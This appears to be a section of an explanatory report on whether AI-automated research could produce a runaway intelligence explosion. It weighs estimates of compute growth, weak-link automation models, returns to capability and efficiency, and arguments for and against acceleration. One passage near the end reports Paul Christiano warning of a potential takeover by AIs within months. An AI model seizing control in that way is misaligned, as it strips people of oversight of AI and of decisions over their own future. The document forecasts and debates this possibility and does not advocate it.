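The supply of chips is still growing, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Existing AI trends depend heavily on such growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute rises tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold gain in hardware per dollar, a 2.5-fold rise in spending on hardware and a threefold gain from better algorithms, then round down. If spending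 stopped rising, effective compute would double every 5.5 months instead of every 3.4. AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress from threefold to 7.5-fold a year to make up the difference.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI doing the work behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the AI would then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after that. Continued indefinitely, this pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into four years. If chip research gets harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured (a β of 0.2), they would take about 4.7 years. Finding new ideas would therefore hardly be the obstacle, but Solomonoff's example leaves out factories, and a new generation of chips needs plants that cost billions of dollars and take years to build.

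Training data may be another limit. AI can make its own data in mathematics by generating problems and keeping only the answers it can verify, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains. This is much harder for work with no clear test of success. AI also needs far more examples than people do to learn the same thing, and fixing that will probably take a new approach to training.

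### Work that people still have to do

In the loop described so far, AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, that part can hold up the rest. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the steps become almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change. The whole algorithm then runs only ten times as fast.

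The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of economic growth around such weak links in 2019, and Tadepalli applies it to AI research. Suppose AI can do a share α of the research tasks, with unlimited compute to do them, while a fixed number of people do everything else. Research can then grow to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what those people could do alone. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

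| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, σ = 0 | Most research possible, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

Thorstad's algorithm is the case with σ = 0, where each task needs a fixed amount of work. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, a value from a model of AI and the economy. With either value, automating the last few percent of tasks matters far more than automating the first half.

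AI companies seem to be a long way from that last few percent. Naam reproduces an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. Without human help, models at OpenAI finished 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. If the failures were independent, the models would finish a chain of ten such tasks without help only 22% of the time.

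### Two conditions for a runaway

Aghion, Jones and Jones concluded that explosive growth requires full automation. Tadepalli, at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that such growth can begin before then if the share of work left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

In this model, AI can improve in capability (the share of research tasks it can do) or efficiency (how much work it does per chip on those tasks). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more kinds of work, but the same chips are spread across them, so there are no more AI researchers than before. Progress can run away only if returns are above 1 on both, and in the long run the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

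Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency at a fixed level of performance has grown by 0.92 logarithmic units a year, while research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, has grown by 0.86. Dividing the first figure by the second gives returns to research effort of 1.07.

Nobody has a complete list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability from the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023. Tadepalli attributes about 46% of that growth to better software rather than more compute. In METR's task set, longer tasks make up a shrinking share of the total work, at a rate that implies each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. With σ = 0.61, this gives returns to capability of 3.45.

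Both central estimates are above 1, but the estimate for efficiency is only just above it. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, and held in 80% of the simulations.

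Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten. One, based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only algorithmic improvements that help equally at any scale, is about 9% a year. With that figure alone, the returns to efficiency would be about 0.1. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a runaway, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

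The capability estimate looks safer than it is. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, whereas real models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. It also assumes that horizons grow as fast on actual research as on METR's tasks. If the other inputs are right, the horizon for research work must double at least every 15 months to keep returns above 1. The horizon that Naam derives from OpenAI's own research tasks was roughly flat over the first seven months of 2026. If it stays that flat for another year, capability could become the tighter limit.

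The model leaves out compute for experiments, which makes a runaway look easier. It also treats AI that picks research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, which may make a runaway look harder. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces a paper by nine economists that also distinguishes capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, the paper's approach needs fewer assumptions but can make less use of past data.

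### The case for a slowdown

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to start improving itself autonomously at some point, but thinks diminishing returns would prevent a runaway unless there were a major conceptual breakthrough. If his estimate is interpreted as an estimate of r, it implies a value between 0.1 and 0.2, well below all the central estimates in the table.

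The best reply is that today's loop is weak largely because people still have to direct it. AI's ability to work alone could improve quickly, and the weak-link model shows that the effect of automation rises steeply once few tasks are left to automate. Naam grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who linked faster AI progress to faster growth in spending, also find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but a runaway is still possible if β is below λ. In the example with β = 0.8, progress speeds up even though each doubling raises the amount of research needed to keep growing at the same pace by 74%.

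Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence and doubts only that its intelligence would then grow explosively. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue over many orders of magnitude, so its supporters need correspondingly strong evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionally more intelligent machines, citing how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person would have. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made.

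Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those figures fit a gap ratio of about 0.58, which with λ = 1 requires an r of about 4.5, above every range in the table. Thorstad is right that Bostrom's example is extreme, but a runaway could be far slower.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess ratings are logarithmic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a steady rise in rating means a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Which scale matters for the loop depends on how much research a better AI can do, which chess ratings don't measure.

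Ord agrees with Thorstad that measurements over a short period can't establish an explosion, but adds that they can't rule one out either. Returns could later rise above 1 or fall below it.

Ege Erdil, who led the chess study, expects a longer wait than most people in the debate. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A low estimate from chess is weak evidence about language models, since easy improvements may run out sooner in a single game than in AI as a whole.

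### The case for acceleration

Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems in about three years. He argues that both fields have many easy discoveries for a researcher who is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from distant specialties. In both, AI can also check its answers and practise thousands of times. He calculates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

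Mathematics shows how suddenly AI can master a field, so AI's weakness at research today is weak evidence that research will remain out of reach. But a computer can check a proof without training a new model, whereas a new training method may need a large and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works. Suppose there are as many automated researchers as there are people now, each doing 50 times the work, and compute is fixed. The formula with ρ = −0.2 then gives about five times as much research, not 50. That would be a huge but one-time speed-up. Progress would keep accelerating only if the loop supplied enough further researchers to outpace the rising difficulty of research.

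AI could get around a shortage of compute by wasting less of it. Suppose AI chose its experiments better and so doubled the research it got from each chip every three months. After a year, each of a company's chips would yield 16 times as much research, a much bigger gain than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new chip capacity. The last column of the table of estimates would then be too pessimistic, because it assumes AI gets no better at using each experiment.

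The other side can reply that even well-chosen experiments still have to be run. Once a researcher rarely runs a useless experiment, little waste is left to cut, so gains like these couldn't continue for long. The gains would also have to carry over to the largest training runs, where a mistake costs the most.

Some forecasters became more confident of an acceleration after METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, one of them is Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who argued that human output had grown faster than exponentially. In November he said that very rapid progress could come very soon, with a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. METR's report supports the view that AI already speeds up research, but a speed-up at a company whose staff, compute and spending are still growing doesn't show what r would be without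 that growth.

### How many doublings before a limit

Even with r above 1, progress may not accelerate for many doublings if compute is fixed. In the formula with ρ = −0.2, a 1% increase in labour at first brings 0.5% more research, and the effect weakens as labour grows. Progress therefore speeds up only if r starts above 2, and none of the central estimates in the table is that high. With an r of 3, doublings of efficiency would get shorter until labour had grown 32-fold, which takes five doublings. With an r of 4, they would get shorter for about eight doublings. In both cases, each later doubling would take longer than the last unless the company got more chips or used them better.

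Ord thinks it very likely that each round of research has a minimum length, which would also end the acceleration. AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but redesigning how a model is trained takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. AI could shorten each of these a good deal, but probably not to zero. If each round then brought the same percentage gain, growth would become exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually AI would approach some ceiling, and growth would level off into an S-curve.

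Suppose automation makes research five times as fast, so that efficiency doubles in a little under two months instead of about nine. If each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last, after about 15 doublings, or a little over a year, the doubling time will have shrunk to a week and software will be more than 30,000 times as efficient as at the start. If doublings can't get any shorter than that, growth continues at one doubling a week. For comparison, one study that Tadepalli cites accounts for a gain of about 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly 13 doublings, and nobody knows whether 15 more are possible on the same hardware.

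If each doubling instead takes 1.23 times as long as the last, progress gradually slows, and the doubling time would be back to nine months after seven or eight doublings. By then, software would be nearly 200 times as efficient. That gain would have taken about two and a half years, compared with almost six at the old pace. So although progress would be slowing during those first few years, it would still be faster than people had ever seen before.
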